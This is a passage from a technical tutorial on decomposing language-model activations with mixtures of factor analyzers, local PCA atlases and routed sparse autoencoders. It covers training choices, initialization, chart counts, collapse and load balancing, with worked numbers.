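Ghahramani and Hinton fitted the model with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step keeps the parameters fixed and computes, for every activation, each chart's responsibility and the mean and second moment of its factors. The M-step keeps those values fixed and refits each chart by weighted linear regression of the activations on the factors. The slopes become the new loadings, the intercept the new centroid, and the variance left over in each coordinate the new noise variance. Each chart's average responsibility becomes its mixture weight.

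An EM round never lowers the likelihood, and there is no learning rate to tune. *Automatic Differentiation in Mixture Models* (2018) notes that EM also keeps the covariance matrices valid and the mixture weights summing to 1. But every round has to go through the whole dataset.

Gradient descent updates the parameters after each small batch instead, by following the gradient of the log-likelihood. For a centroid, the gradient is

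$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \mu_k} = r_k(x)\, C_k^{-1}(x - \mu_k)$$

Each activation pulls a chart's centroid towards itself in proportion to the chart's responsibility for that activation. A chart with almost no responsibility for any activation therefore hardly moves, and may never leave a bad starting position.

*Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Gepperth, 2023) showed that gradient descent can work even when the centroids start at random values near zero. Gepperth let the centroids settle first by training them alone for 15 passes through the data, then trained all the parameters together for 50. The method also learns the inverse covariance matrices directly, so using the finished model requires no matrix inversions. But these matrices can become invalid during training, so the algorithm must check their eigenvalues after every step and rescale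 loadings where necessary. Training converged in all ten repetitions on images of digits and of clothing. Those mixtures had 25 charts with four loadings each, for images of 784 pixels, so the result may not carry over to thousands of charts.

EM may no longer be limited to small datasets either. *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) combines MFAs with an approximate form of EM whose computation grows more slowly than the size of the problem. It fitted mixtures with over 10 billion parameters to about 100 million images in less than nine hours on one CPU. These mixtures have more parameters than any of Shafran and colleagues' and were fitted to about as many data points.

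### The recipe for Gemma and Llama

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, one for each combination of four layers and three sizes. The layers are about one-third and two-thirds of the way through each language model.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Layers | 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B; 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B |
| Number of charts, K | 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 |
| Rank, R | 10 in every chart |
| Training data | 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of texts |
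| Starting centroids | K-means on a random sample of 4 million activations |
| Starting loadings | random values from a standard normal distribution |
| Starting mixture weights | 1/K for each chart |
| Noise Ψ | one diagonal matrix for all charts, initially the identity |
| Training | gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood |

K-means repeatedly assigns each activation to its nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the mean of its activations. This provides the starting centroids for the mixture, much like Gepperth's first phase. With 32,000 charts, a sample of 4 million activations averages 125 per starting centroid.

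Shafran and colleagues compared K-means with two simpler ways to initialize the centroids. One places each centroid on a randomly chosen activation, and the other draws the centroids from a normal distribution without using the data. They counted the steps until the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between iterations, and measured the distances between the final centroids.

| Starting centroids | Steps to convergence | Distance between centroids (mean ± standard deviation) |
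|---|---|---|
| Random activations | 26,136 | 143.76 ± 106.18 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.26 ± 65.41 |
| Random values | 38,880 | 71.92 ± 10.33 |

Initializing with K-means gave the best likelihood. Starting from random activations took 7% fewer steps and didn't require running K-means, but it was more likely to end in a poor local optimum. Starting from random values was the slowest and often led to poor solutions.

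A wide spread in the distances between centroids is not always good. Random activations produced the widest spread but a worse likelihood than K-means, perhaps because some centroids started on outliers. The narrow range for random values is a clearer warning sign. In high dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart. With a variance of 1 and Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the centroids would start about 68 apart, so a final average of 72 could mean that many had hardly moved. This is only a possible explanation, because Shafran and colleagues do not report the variance they used.

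The other starting values can be improved. Starting the noise covariance Ψ at the identity matrix is sensible if the entries of an activation vary by about 1 within a cluster, but in layer 8 of Llama they vary far less. A researcher who has already run K-means can set Ψ to the average variance within the clusters and each cluster's loadings to its leading principal components.

### How many charts

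Ghahramani and Hinton suggest fitting several values of K and R and choosing the pair with the highest likelihood on held-out data. If there are too few charts, one chart may cover unrelated regimes, and its high-density examples will have little in common. Charts split coherent regimes or end up empty when there are too many. In Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, going from 1,000 to 8,000 charts reduced the reconstruction error considerably more than going from 8,000 to 32,000.

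Large mixtures can also have too little data for each chart. Kaya and Salah (2015), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, remove any chart whose responsibilities add up to less than half its number of parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, a chart of rank 10 has 25,344 parameters of its own, so it would need a total responsibility of at least 12,672 to be kept. With 100 million activations, the average total per chart is 100,000 in a mixture of 1,000 charts, 12,500 in one of 8,000 and 3,125 in one of 32,000. The rule would remove a typical chart from the largest mixture. It is a strict rule, because it ignores how much a chart improves the fit and so would delete a small but distinct cluster. Still, it is a reason to check whether the smaller charts reappear when the mixture is refitted on different documents.

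Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, saw this kind of overfitting on images of faces. They started with 20 charts of rank 288 and then divided each into five. The mixture began to overfit when each new chart could adjust its loadings freely. When the five charts from each parent shared its loadings and differed only within its subspace, the likelihood kept rising on both training and held-out images. Sharing loadings could also help with activations if neighbouring charts vary in similar ways, though it would limit how much their directions could differ.

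Empty charts are easy to find because their responsibilities on held-out activations sum to nearly zero. They do little harm in themselves, but they make the mixture effectively smaller than its nominal K. Moving an empty chart's centroid to an activation that the mixture fits badly may bring the chart back into use. When centroids are initialized at random activations, Shafran and colleagues suggest redrawing those that start too close together to help prevent empty charts.

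### How many directions in each chart

Shafran and colleagues chose rank 10 as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping training computationally manageable. They used the same rank everywhere for simplicity, and describe it as a conservative choice that helps avoid badly conditioned loadings. For two causal benchmarks, they trained much smaller mixtures on the benchmarks' own data. They tried ranks of 10 and 20 with 25 or 50 charts on one benchmark, and ranks of 25 and 50 with 100 or 250 charts on the other.

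*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts with many possible values, such as animals or days of the week, independently tests MFAs with 9,000 charts and ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. These were trained on activations from four newer or larger models: Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B. On Gemma-3-1B, rank made little difference to the scores of methods that, like MFA, place their directions around a centre. This may reflect the test more than the activations, because a baseline that samples points around a concept's mean in all directions, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 out of 2 on the same model, compared with 1.40 for MFA. The baseline did much worse on the other three models, so the directions mattered more there.

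If the rank is too low, the loadings cannot represent all the correlated variation, and the diagonal noise or additional charts have to absorb the rest. To detect this, the researcher can run PCA on the reconstruction residuals of activations that belong mainly to one chart. If one direction still has much more variance than the noise should produce, the chart needs another factor. If the rank is too high, some loadings add almost nothing. The eigenvalues of W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k measure how strong each direction is compared with the noise, and the coordinate along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks to λ/(1 + λ) of its original size. The coordinate keeps 80% of its size in the worked example, where λ is 4, but would keep only 9% if λ were 0.1.

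Several methods let the rank vary between charts:

- Kaya and Salah start with one chart and one factor. In each round they try two changes, and run EM after each. One change splits the chart whose activations look least Gaussian, and the other adds a factor to the chart whose modelled covariance differs most from the observed covariance. They keep the change that gives the shorter description of the parameters and the data together. When neither change helps, they remove charts one at a time and finally return the best mixture they found along the way.
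- Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, average over the possible parameter values instead of choosing the best ones. This determines both the number of charts and the number of factors in each.
- *Dynamic Mixture of Finite Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2023) uses a prior that pulls later columns of the loading matrix more strongly towards zero. The columns that remain active determine a chart's rank.

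These methods suit smaller mixtures. Kaya and Salah's algorithm adds one chart or one factor at a time, so building 32,000 charts of rank 10 would take hundreds of thousands of rounds of EM. Training all charts with the same generous rank and then dropping the directions with small eigenvalues from each takes less compute. This reduces the rank of charts for which 10 is too many, but it doesn't add directions to a chart that needs 30.

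### Shared noise and collapsed charts

Ghahramani and Hinton give all charts the same noise matrix, which they interpret as sensor noise. They mention that each chart could have its own matrix, and Tang and colleagues and Gepperth both do this. Separate matrices allow the noise to be small in one region and large in another, but they add 74 million parameters for 32,000 charts in Gemma-2-2B.

It also allows charts to collapse. A chart of rank 10 can pass exactly through 11 activations. If it is fitted only to those, its noise variance can shrink towards zero and its density at those points grows without limit. The effect is large in high dimensions, because halving the noise's standard deviation multiplies the density by about 2 for each of the 2,294 directions outside the chart's subspace. The training likelihood then rises sharply even though the chart has only memorized a few activations.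 *Maximum likelihood estimation in constrained parameter spaces for mixtures of factor analyzers* (2013) prevents such collapses by restricting the parameters during EM, which also reduces the number of spurious local optima.

Shared noise largely solves the problem, because one chart cannot shrink it without making the activations in all the other charts less probable. The noise variance can still fall to zero for an entry of x that is constant across the whole dataset. Gepperth had this problem with pixels that never change, and set an upper limit on the precision, the inverse of the noise variance. But shared noise has to fit both tight and loose regions. In a loose region, the extra variation makes activations look improbable, and training may add charts there only to cover the spread.

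The signs of collapse are a very small determinant of C_k, a few activations that account for nearly all of a chart's responsibility, and a training likelihood that rises while the held-out likelihood falls. Repeated text can also cause collapse, because a chart can fit itself to the nearly identical activations from many copies of one passage.

### Near-certain responsibilities

A split as even as the 67% and 33% in the worked example is unusual for a high-dimensional mixture, because differences in log density add up over the coordinates. If one chart's log density is higher by an average of 0.01 per coordinate, the total difference over Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 coordinates is 23, which makes the odds in its favour about ten billion to one. Tang and colleagues expected very little uncertainty about which chart a point belongs to in high dimensions, and used only the most probable one.

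In *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026), Gaussian mixtures also assigned individual images sharply to one component, even though images of the same class were spread over several. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that keeping only the top chart barely changed R², although it also calls MFAs naturally dense. These can both be true if many charts have some responsibility and one has almost all of it.

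A responsibility of 0.9999 is therefore weak evidence that the assignment is right. Its calculation assumes that the activations are Gaussian within each chart, and small violations of that assumption add up over the coordinates just as real differences between charts do. Near a boundary, a slight change in x can shift the responsibilities from near certainty about one chart to near certainty about another. Dividing the log densities by a constant before normalizing gives softer weights, but these are no longer the posterior probabilities of the fitted model.

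### Unfamiliar activations

Responsibilities always add up to 1, even when no chart fits. In the worked example, the activation (20, 0) lies almost nine standard deviations from the centroid of chart 1. Chart 2 fits even worse, so chart 1's responsibility differs from 1 by only about 3 × 10⁻³². A researcher who looked only at the responsibilities would think that (20, 0) is a far clearer case than (3, 1).

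Shafran and colleagues describe MFA's dependence on its training data as a key limitation. The mixture models the activations it was trained on, so it may assign a rare or unfamiliar activation to the nearest chart and reconstruct it badly. More charts can improve coverage of the training data, but they don't guarantee a good fit in regions outside it. For example, a mixture trained on The Pile might have no suitable chart for the formatting of a chatbot's conversations.

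The density p(x) contains the information missing from the responsibilities. Its logarithm is −4.3 at (3, 1) and −43.3 at (20, 0). The local coordinate at (20, 0) is also a warning, since its size is 8 and should rarely exceed 3. Before interpreting a chart assignment, a researcher can compare log p(x) with its distribution on held-out training text and set aside any activation below, say, the 1st percentile. Gepperth used MFAs to detect outliers among images. A mixture can also assign high density to unfamiliar inputs, so the cut-off for activations should be checked on a kind of text known to be absent from the training data.

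## Building a local PCA atlas

Like an MFA, a local PCA atlas has a centroid and a few directions for each chart, but it needs no probability model. The researcher clusters the activations, usually with K-means, then runs PCA in each cluster and keeps the first R directions. Kambhatla and Leen developed this method for speech and images in *Dimension Reduction by Local Principal Component Analysis* (1997).

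The atlas encodes an activation x as a chart index k and R coordinates, z_j = w_{k,j} · (x − μ_k). On the training data, the mean squared error within a chart equals the total variance along the dropped directions.

### Nearest centroid or best reconstruction

K-means draws the clusters before PCA has found any directions, so the clusters may not suit the directions. Kambhatla and Leen, in *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*, an earlier conference paper, also tried assigning each point to the chart that reconstructs it best. The squared error of chart k on activation x is

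$$e_k(x) = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{R} z_j^2$$

A nearest-centroid router compares only the first term. Subtracting the second removes the part of the distance explained by the chart's own directions. Because e_k depends on those directions, training has to alternate between assigning every activation to the chart with the smallest e_k and recomputing each chart's centroid and principal components. Neither step can raise the total error on the training data, so the procedure settles at a local minimum. It is also called K-flats, because each chart is flat and has R dimensions.

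The two charts from the worked MFA example show how the rules disagree. Chart 1 has its centroid at (0, 0) and a horizontal direction, and chart 2 has its centroid at (5, 0) and a vertical direction. Each cell gives the value for chart 1, then for chart 2.

| | x = (3, 1) | x = (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | 3.16 and 2.24 | 7.07 and 2.24 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
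| Squared distance divided by variance | 2.8 and 4.2 | 10.8 and 4.2 |
| Nearest centroid picks | chart 2 | chart 2 |
| Best reconstruction picks | chart 1 | chart 1 |
| MFA favours | chart 1 | chart 2 |

Assigning activations by reconstruction error puts (7, 1) in chart 1, although the point is far from every activation that chart 1 describes. Each chart's flat piece extends without limit, and distance along it doesn't add to the error. A chart can therefore collect activations from opposite ends of the space, which makes it hard to label. Nearest-centroid regions are compact, and it's easy to explain why an activation belongs to one.

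Kambhatla and Leen compared the rules on vowel sounds, which they reduced from 32 numbers to 2, and on pictures of faces, which they reduced from 50 numbers to 5. The errors below are fractions of the data's mean squared length, with the number of charts in brackets.

| Data | One global PCA | Nearest centroid | Best reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels from new speakers | 0.0060 | 0.0037 (50) | 0.0031 (45) |
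| 20 held-out faces | 0.458 | 0.140 (20) | 0.099 (25) |
| All 160 faces, after training on all of them | 0.405 | 0.0009 (50) | 0.0017 (50) |

Both atlases beat global PCA, though they store many more vectors. Assigning by reconstruction gave the lower error on new data. The reversal in the last row probably means little, because with 50 charts for 160 faces, each chart gets about three faces on average, and a chart with five directions can fit any six points exactly. Kambhatla and Leen also trained neural networks with a narrow middle layer. The best network had an error of 0.052 on the held-out faces, lower than both atlases, but took about 100 times as long to train as the better atlas. On the vowels, the networks barely improved on global PCA.

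### The link to factor analyzers

Tipping and Bishop (1999) gave local PCA a probability model, the mixture of probabilistic PCA. It differs from an MFA mainly in its noise, which has the same variance σ² in every entry of x instead of a separate variance for each. The worked example already meets this condition. If λ_{k,j} is the variance of chart k along direction j, including the noise, the density satisfies

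$$-2 \log p(x \mid k) = \sum_{j=1}^{R} \frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_{k,j}} + \frac{e_k(x)}{\sigma^2} + c_k$$

where c_k doesn't depend on x. The first term is the charge for distance along the chart that plain reconstruction lacks. If all charts share σ² and it shrinks towards zero, the middle term outweighs the others and the mixture picks the chart with the best reconstruction. With no directions at all and equal mixture weights, it picks the nearest centroid.

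For a single chart, the maximum-likelihood directions are the leading principal components, and the maximum-likelihood σ² is the average variance of the dropped directions. A researcher can therefore turn a finished PCA atlas into a probability model without further training, and use its density to flag unfamiliar activations. The drawback of the simpler noise model is that PCA will use a direction to represent one erratic entry of x if that entry's variance is large enough, whereas an MFA can model it as noise.

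### How error falls with the number of charts

An atlas approximates a curved shape with flat pieces, and a circle shows how fast the approximation improves. Cut a circle of radius 1 into K equal arcs and replace each arc by its chord. Half an arc spans an angle of π/K, so the middle of the chord lies cos(π/K) from the centre, while the arc lies at distance 1. The largest gap is

$$1 - \cos\frac{\pi}{K} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{2K^2}$$

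The largest gap between an arc and its chord is 0.076 with 8 charts and 0.019 with 16, so doubling the number of charts divides the gap by four and the squared error by sixteen. The PCA line fits slightly better than the chord because it passes through the mean of the arc. Its largest gap is 0.051 with 8 charts and also falls by a factor of four when the number of charts doubles. If each chart has only a centroid, placed at the middle of its arc, the largest error is 0.39 with 8 charts and 0.20 with 16, so doubling the number of charts divides the squared error by only four.

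The same reasoning applies to any smooth shape. In *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment*, Zhang and Zha use a Taylor expansion to show that the error of a local flat approximation grows with the square of the patch's size, so the squared error grows with the fourth power. On a q-dimensional manifold, halving the patch size takes about 2^q times as many patches, because each must be cut in half along q directions.

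Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, turned this into bounds on the mean squared error for large K:

$$E_{\text{centroids}} \le A\,K^{-2/q}, \qquad E_{\text{flats}} \le B\,\kappa^{4/q}\,K^{-4/q}$$

A depends on how the data are spread over the manifold and on q, while B depends only on q. The number κ adds up the curvature over the whole manifold, so one small, sharply bent region does little harm. The dimension d of the surrounding space doesn't appear. The rate for flats assumes noise-free data and charts with as many directions as the manifold has dimensions. If the errors follow these rates, halving them requires multiplying K by the following factors:

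| Dimension of the manifold, q | Centroids only | Charts with q directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 40 | about 1 million | 1,024 |

Activations behave as if q were fairly large. Shafran and colleagues also measured a K-means baseline that replaces each activation with its nearest centroid. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 centroids lowered its error by 22% to 28% in three of the four layers they studied (the figures for the fourth are too coarsely rounded to tell). If the K^(−2/q) rate held exactly, q would be 21 to 28. The estimate is rough because activations are noisy and K may be too small for the rate to apply, but it suggests that ten directions per chart leave out much of the local variation.

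Even so, those ten directions reduced error more than extra centroids did. The baseline's error was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of an MFA with the same number of charts. In every layer, an MFA with 1,000 charts did at least as well as 32,000 centroids alone, to the precision reported, while storing about a third as many vectors.

More charts also need more data. Canas and colleagues' bound on the sampling error is proportional to K/√n for n data points, while the approximation error shrinks as K grows. When K is chosen to balance the two, the bound on the total error falls as n^(−2/(q+4)). At q = 20, halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. This is an upper bound, so an actual atlas may improve faster, but adding charts can increase the error when data are scarce. Canas and colleagues give the example of fitting centroids to two random points on a 100-dimensional sphere of radius 1. One centroid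 halfway between the points has an expected squared error of about 1.5 on new points, while a separate centroid at each point gives an error of about 2.

### An atlas of Llama 3.2

Javidnia built local PCA atlases to study how descriptions of neighbouring regions fail to fit together. The framework borrows from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about assembling local data into a global whole, but the construction itself is simple:

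1. Collect about 200,000 activations, each with 3,072 entries, from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The texts are Wikipedia articles, web pages and computer code, in sequences of 256 tokens, and the sample takes every eighth token.
2. Divide the activations into 128 clusters.
3. Connect each centroid to its six nearest neighbours, which produces a graph with 580 edges.
4. Run PCA in each cluster and keep 32 directions.

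For some measurements, Javidnia also fitted a sparse dictionary of 256 directions in each chart. The graph's edges mark which pairs of charts to estimate maps between. Javidnia fitted each map using activations whose two nearest centroids were those of the pair, and required at least 256 such activations. Only 192 of the 580 edges yielded a map, and the largest connected group contained 90 of the 128 charts.

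Javidnia repeated the construction on Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, at six layers of Llama from 4 to 24, and with 64, 128 or 256 charts of rank 16 or 32. A smaller share of the charts was connected in finer atlases, with the largest connected group holding 55 of 64 charts but only 99 of 256. Since the number of activations stayed the same, fewer of them lay near each boundary between charts. This is a reason to use fewer charts when comparing features across them, or to collect more data as the number of charts grows.

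As a control, Javidnia replaced the PCA directions with random ones. The typical mismatch between neighbouring charts rose from 0.21 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the PCA directions reflect structure that neighbours share. This is a lenient test, because two random sets of 32 directions in 3,072 dimensions barely overlap. A separate test with five random seeds gave stable results, but it reused the same activations and clusters, so it doesn't show whether a new clustering would produce the same charts.

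K-means finds only a local optimum. Canas and colleagues cite a guarantee that k-means++, which spreads out the starting centroids, has an expected error of at most 8(ln K + 2) times the minimum, or about 55 times for 128 charts. Results are usually far better than that, but a researcher should still run the clustering several times and check which charts recur.

### Choices that can mislead

As with an MFA, held-out documents are the best guide to the number of charts and their rank. Charts can have different ranks if the router assigns each activation to the nearest centroid. If it instead picks the chart with the best reconstruction, a chart with more directions is assigned some activations only because of its higher rank, so the ranks should be equal or the rule should penalize extra directions.

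Normalization affects which activations count as near each other. A few entries of a language model's activations can be much larger than the rest, and squared distance magnifies the difference. Suppose 3,071 entries have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100. That entry then accounts for 77% of the average squared distance between activations, so K-means mostly splits the data by its value. The first PCA direction in each chart may also mostly capture variation in that entry.

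Dividing every entry by its standard deviation prevents this, but it also gives more weight to entries that hardly matter to the language model. Scaling each activation to length 1 keeps long activations from dominating, but it doesn't help if the same entry is large in every activation. It also discards distance from the origin, which an atlas could use to separate charts. Whichever method the researcher picks, they must convert the reconstructions back to the original units before comparing their error with an SAE's.

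Token sampling affects the clusters too, because a chart can form around a position in the sequence as well as around a common word. Taking every eighth token from 256-token sequences selects the same 32 positions each time if the count always starts at the same place. If it starts at the first token, that position supplies one activation in 32, or about 6,000 out of 200,000. First-token activations are often unusual enough to form their own cluster, which reflects the sampling more than the text. Drawing positions at random and leaving out the first few tokens avoids the problem. The researcher should then tabulate the most common tokens, positions and source datasets for each chart. If 90% of a chart's activations share a token or a position, that is enough to explain the chart.

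Finally, each chart needs enough activations for a stable basis. Javidnia's 128 charts contain about 1,560 activations each on average, roughly half as many as there are dimensions. With that many samples of pure noise of variance 1 in 3,072 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that PCA will find a leading direction with an apparent variance of about

$$\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{3072}{1560}}\right)^2 \approx 5.8$$

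With 256 charts and half as many activations in each, the figure rises to 8.9. Real clusters vary more in some directions than in others, so their strongest directions are easier to find than this suggests. But the weaker ones among the 32 may be mostly noise.

To test for this, the researcher can split the documents into two halves, keep the clusters fixed, and run PCA on each half separately. If the columns of B₁ and B₂ are the two sets of R directions for one chart, their overlap is

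$$\frac{1}{R}\,\lVert B_1^\top B_2 \rVert_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and averages R/d for random ones, which is about 0.01 for Javidnia's atlas. Comparing whole subspaces is safer than comparing individual directions, because two directions with nearly equal variance can rotate into each other from one half to the other without changing the subspace. If the overlap is low, lowering the rank or merging the chart with a neighbour will usually help more than interpreting its directions.

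## Training a routed sparse autoencoder

Local PCA takes little compute to fit, but wide SAEs take a lot to train, and researchers first divided them into experts to reduce that compute. A standard TopK SAE scores every feature in its dictionary for each activation, then discards nearly all of the scores. In an online discussion of routed SAEs, Mudide reported that wider TopK SAEs took substantially longer to train even when they all fitted on one GPU, which suggests that the encoder is a major bottleneck.

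### The Switch SAE

The Switch SAE, which Mudide and colleagues introduced in October 2024, uses only one of its N experts for each activation. The routing rule comes from a type of language model that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) described in *Switch Transformers*. The Switch SAE processes an activation x in four steps:

1. The router subtracts a learned offset b_r from x, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per expert, and converts the N scores into probabilities.
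2. The expert with the highest probability, i*, opens, and the others stay closed.
3. The open expert encodes and decodes x − b like a small TopK SAE with K active features.
4. The model multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability and adds the offset b.

In symbols:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_r(x - b_r)\big), \qquad E_i(u) = W_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_i^{\mathrm{enc}} u)$$

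$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b) + b$$

The multiplication in the last step is what makes the router trainable. Choosing the highest probability is an all-or-nothing decision, so a tiny change in the router's weights usually doesn't affect it, and it provides no gradient. But the probability also scales the output, so it affects the error. If u = x − b and E is the expert's output, then

$$\frac{\partial \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\partial p_{i^*}} = -2\,E \cdot (u - p_{i^*}E)$$

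Training raises the selected expert's probability when a larger multiple of E would bring the reconstruction closer to x, and lowers it otherwise. The training signal doesn't measure how well the other experts would have reconstructed x.

Scaling an expert's output by its router probability can also make the reconstruction too small. Suppose four experts have router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first expert has a probability of 0.64. If it returned exactly x − b, the scaled output would be 36% too short, and the squared error would be 13% of the squared length of x − b. The expert can compensate by learning larger outputs, but how much larger they should be depends on the probability, which varies between activations.

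### What routing saves

Dividing the standard dictionary for GPT-2 small between 16 experts has the following effect:

| | Standard SAE | Switch SAE, 16 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Features stored | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Features compared with each activation | 24,576 | 1,536 |
| Active encoder and decoder parameters | 2 × 768 × 24,576 ≈ 37.7 million | 2 × 768 × 1,536 ≈ 2.4 million |
| Router parameters | none | 768 × 16 = 12,288 |

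The number of active parameters falls by a factor of almost 16. An efficient decoder uses only the K directions that TopK selects, so most of the reduction in computation comes from the encoder. With K = 32, encoding, routing and decoding take about 1.2 million multiplications per activation, compared with 18.9 million for the standard SAE.

Adding experts eventually stops helping, because the router has to score each of them. With m features and N experts, the encoder and router together take

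$$d\left(\frac{m}{N} + N\right)$$

multiplications, which is lowest when N is the square root of m. For 24,576 features that is about 157 experts with 157 features each. Beyond that point, the router's extra work exceeds what the encoder saves.

Routing does not reduce the number of stored parameters, since all 16 experts must stay in memory. A researcher can also use the saved compute to make the experts wider. With roughly the same compute as the standard SAE, 16 experts could each have 24,576 features, or 393,216 in total.

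A routed SAE may not train faster even though it does fewer multiplications. In Bistras and Johnson's experiments, the routed SAE scored one-sixteenth as many features as a control with the same number of parameters, yet took 10% to 12% more processor time. They suspect several causes, including small matrix multiplications and the work of distributing inputs to experts, but did not finish profiling.

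Some implementations also give each expert a fixed number of places per batch. Fedus and colleagues set this number to the average number of tokens per expert times a capacity factor. For a batch of 8,192 activations, 16 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert has 640 places. If the router sends 1,000 activations to one expert, 360 go unprocessed. A language model can pass such tokens to the next layer unchanged, but an SAE has no such bypass and would reconstruct the unprocessed activations as the bare offset b. Bistras and Johnson therefore stop the run with an error if any expert overflows.

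### Load balancing

A router trained only to reduce reconstruction error may end up using only a few experts. *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, traces this to random initial weights, which give some experts higher scores before training starts. Those experts receive more inputs and improve faster, so the router selects them even more often, while an expert that is never selected gets no gradient.

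The Switch SAE counters this with a second loss term, also from Fedus and colleagues. For each batch, f_i is the fraction of activations sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gave it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

The fractions f_i come from counting, so they have no gradient, but the probabilities P_i do. The gradient of the sum with respect to P_i is f_i, so the loss penalizes the probabilities of the most-used experts most heavily. Multiplying the sum by N makes it equal 1 under uniform routing, regardless of the number of experts.

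Suppose four experts receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the activations, and the router assigns them average probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The balancing term before multiplication by α is 4 × (0.385 + 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.015) = 1.72. The term would be 4 if the router sent every activation to one expert with probability 1.

This term can fall below its value under uniform routing, although Fedus and colleagues state that uniform routing minimizes it. Suppose a router with two experts gives 60% of activations probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the other 40% probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The first expert then receives 60% of the activations with an average probability of 0.31, and the term is 0.92, whereas uniform routing gives 1. A value near 1 therefore does not prove that routing is balanced, and it is safer to record the fractions f_i themselves.

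The weight α needs tuning for each dataset. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.00001 for their language models and chose 0.01. That number doesn't carry over to an SAE, because doubling the length of every activation quadruples the squared error but leaves the balancing term unchanged. Normalizing the activations first makes α easier to reuse.

The batch over which balance is measured also matters. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies its effect in mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many expert networks. Training software usually calculates f_i over a handful of text sequences, so even a batch of only computer code has to be spread equally across all experts. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, calculating f_i over 512 sequences instead of 4 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from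 8.17 to 8.04. A random sample from the larger batch, no bigger than the small batch, worked nearly as well, which shows that the variety of the text mattered more than the amount. Experts also specialized more with large batches. Many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with small batches no expert exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics.

A Switch SAE computes both quantities in the balancing loss over a whole batch of activations, as Mudide confirmed. A batch drawn from many shuffled documents is varied enough. If the researcher feeds in one document after another, the loss can prevent the specialization that routing is meant to allow.

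Forcing roughly equal use of experts, even over varied text, may stop them from specializing in particular kinds of text. For this reason, *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open mixture-of-experts language model, calls removing the balancing loss an important goal, although it found that the loss improved training after only a few billion tokens. A gentler option is to add small random perturbations to the router's scores during training, so that underused experts sometimes receive an activation.

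### Why an expert is not a chart

A Switch SAE divides activation space into regions, but it models each region differently from a chart. The regions themselves could match those of a set of charts, because a linear router with a learned offset can reproduce almost any nearest-centroid partition when there are no more experts than dimensions.

All experts share the offset b, so none has its own centroid. Each expert has to use some of its K features to describe where its region lies relative to b, which leaves only the rest to describe variation within the region.

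An expert also covers many subspaces, whereas a chart has one. An expert with 1,536 features and 32 active at a time has about 10⁶⁶ possible active sets. It is more like a small global dictionary for part of the data, and its region may contain many unrelated regimes.

The balancing loss makes the mismatch worse. A mixture of factor analyzers learns a weight for each chart, so a single chart can cover a regime whether it is common or rare. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts, the balancing loss pushes each expert toward about 6% of the activations. If 60% of the activations were English prose and the rest belonged to 15 smaller regimes, balance would require almost ten experts for the prose and leave about six for the other 15 regimes. The boundaries between the prose experts would reflect the balancing loss at least as much as the structure of the activations.

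None of this counts against the Switch SAE as a way to train a wide dictionary with less compute, which was its purpose. But the expert an activation is routed to is weak evidence about that activation until someone has tested what the routes mean.

### Opening several experts

When only one expert opens at a time, experts have the same problem as separate charts, because each must learn common features for itself. Mudide agreed with this criticism soon after publishing the method. If C features are needed everywhere, a dictionary of m features can contain at most

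$$m - (N - 1)\,C$$

different ones. With C = 100 and 24,576 features in total, 16 experts leave room for 23,076 different features. With 128 experts the number is only 11,876, because more than half of each expert's 192 features are copies.

The Scale SAE, from *Beyond Redundancy*, opens several experts for each activation. The router selects the e experts with the highest probabilities, and all their features compete in a single TopK. If T is the set of open experts and z_i contains the scores of expert i that survived, the reconstruction is

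$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,W_i^{\mathrm{dec}} z_i$$

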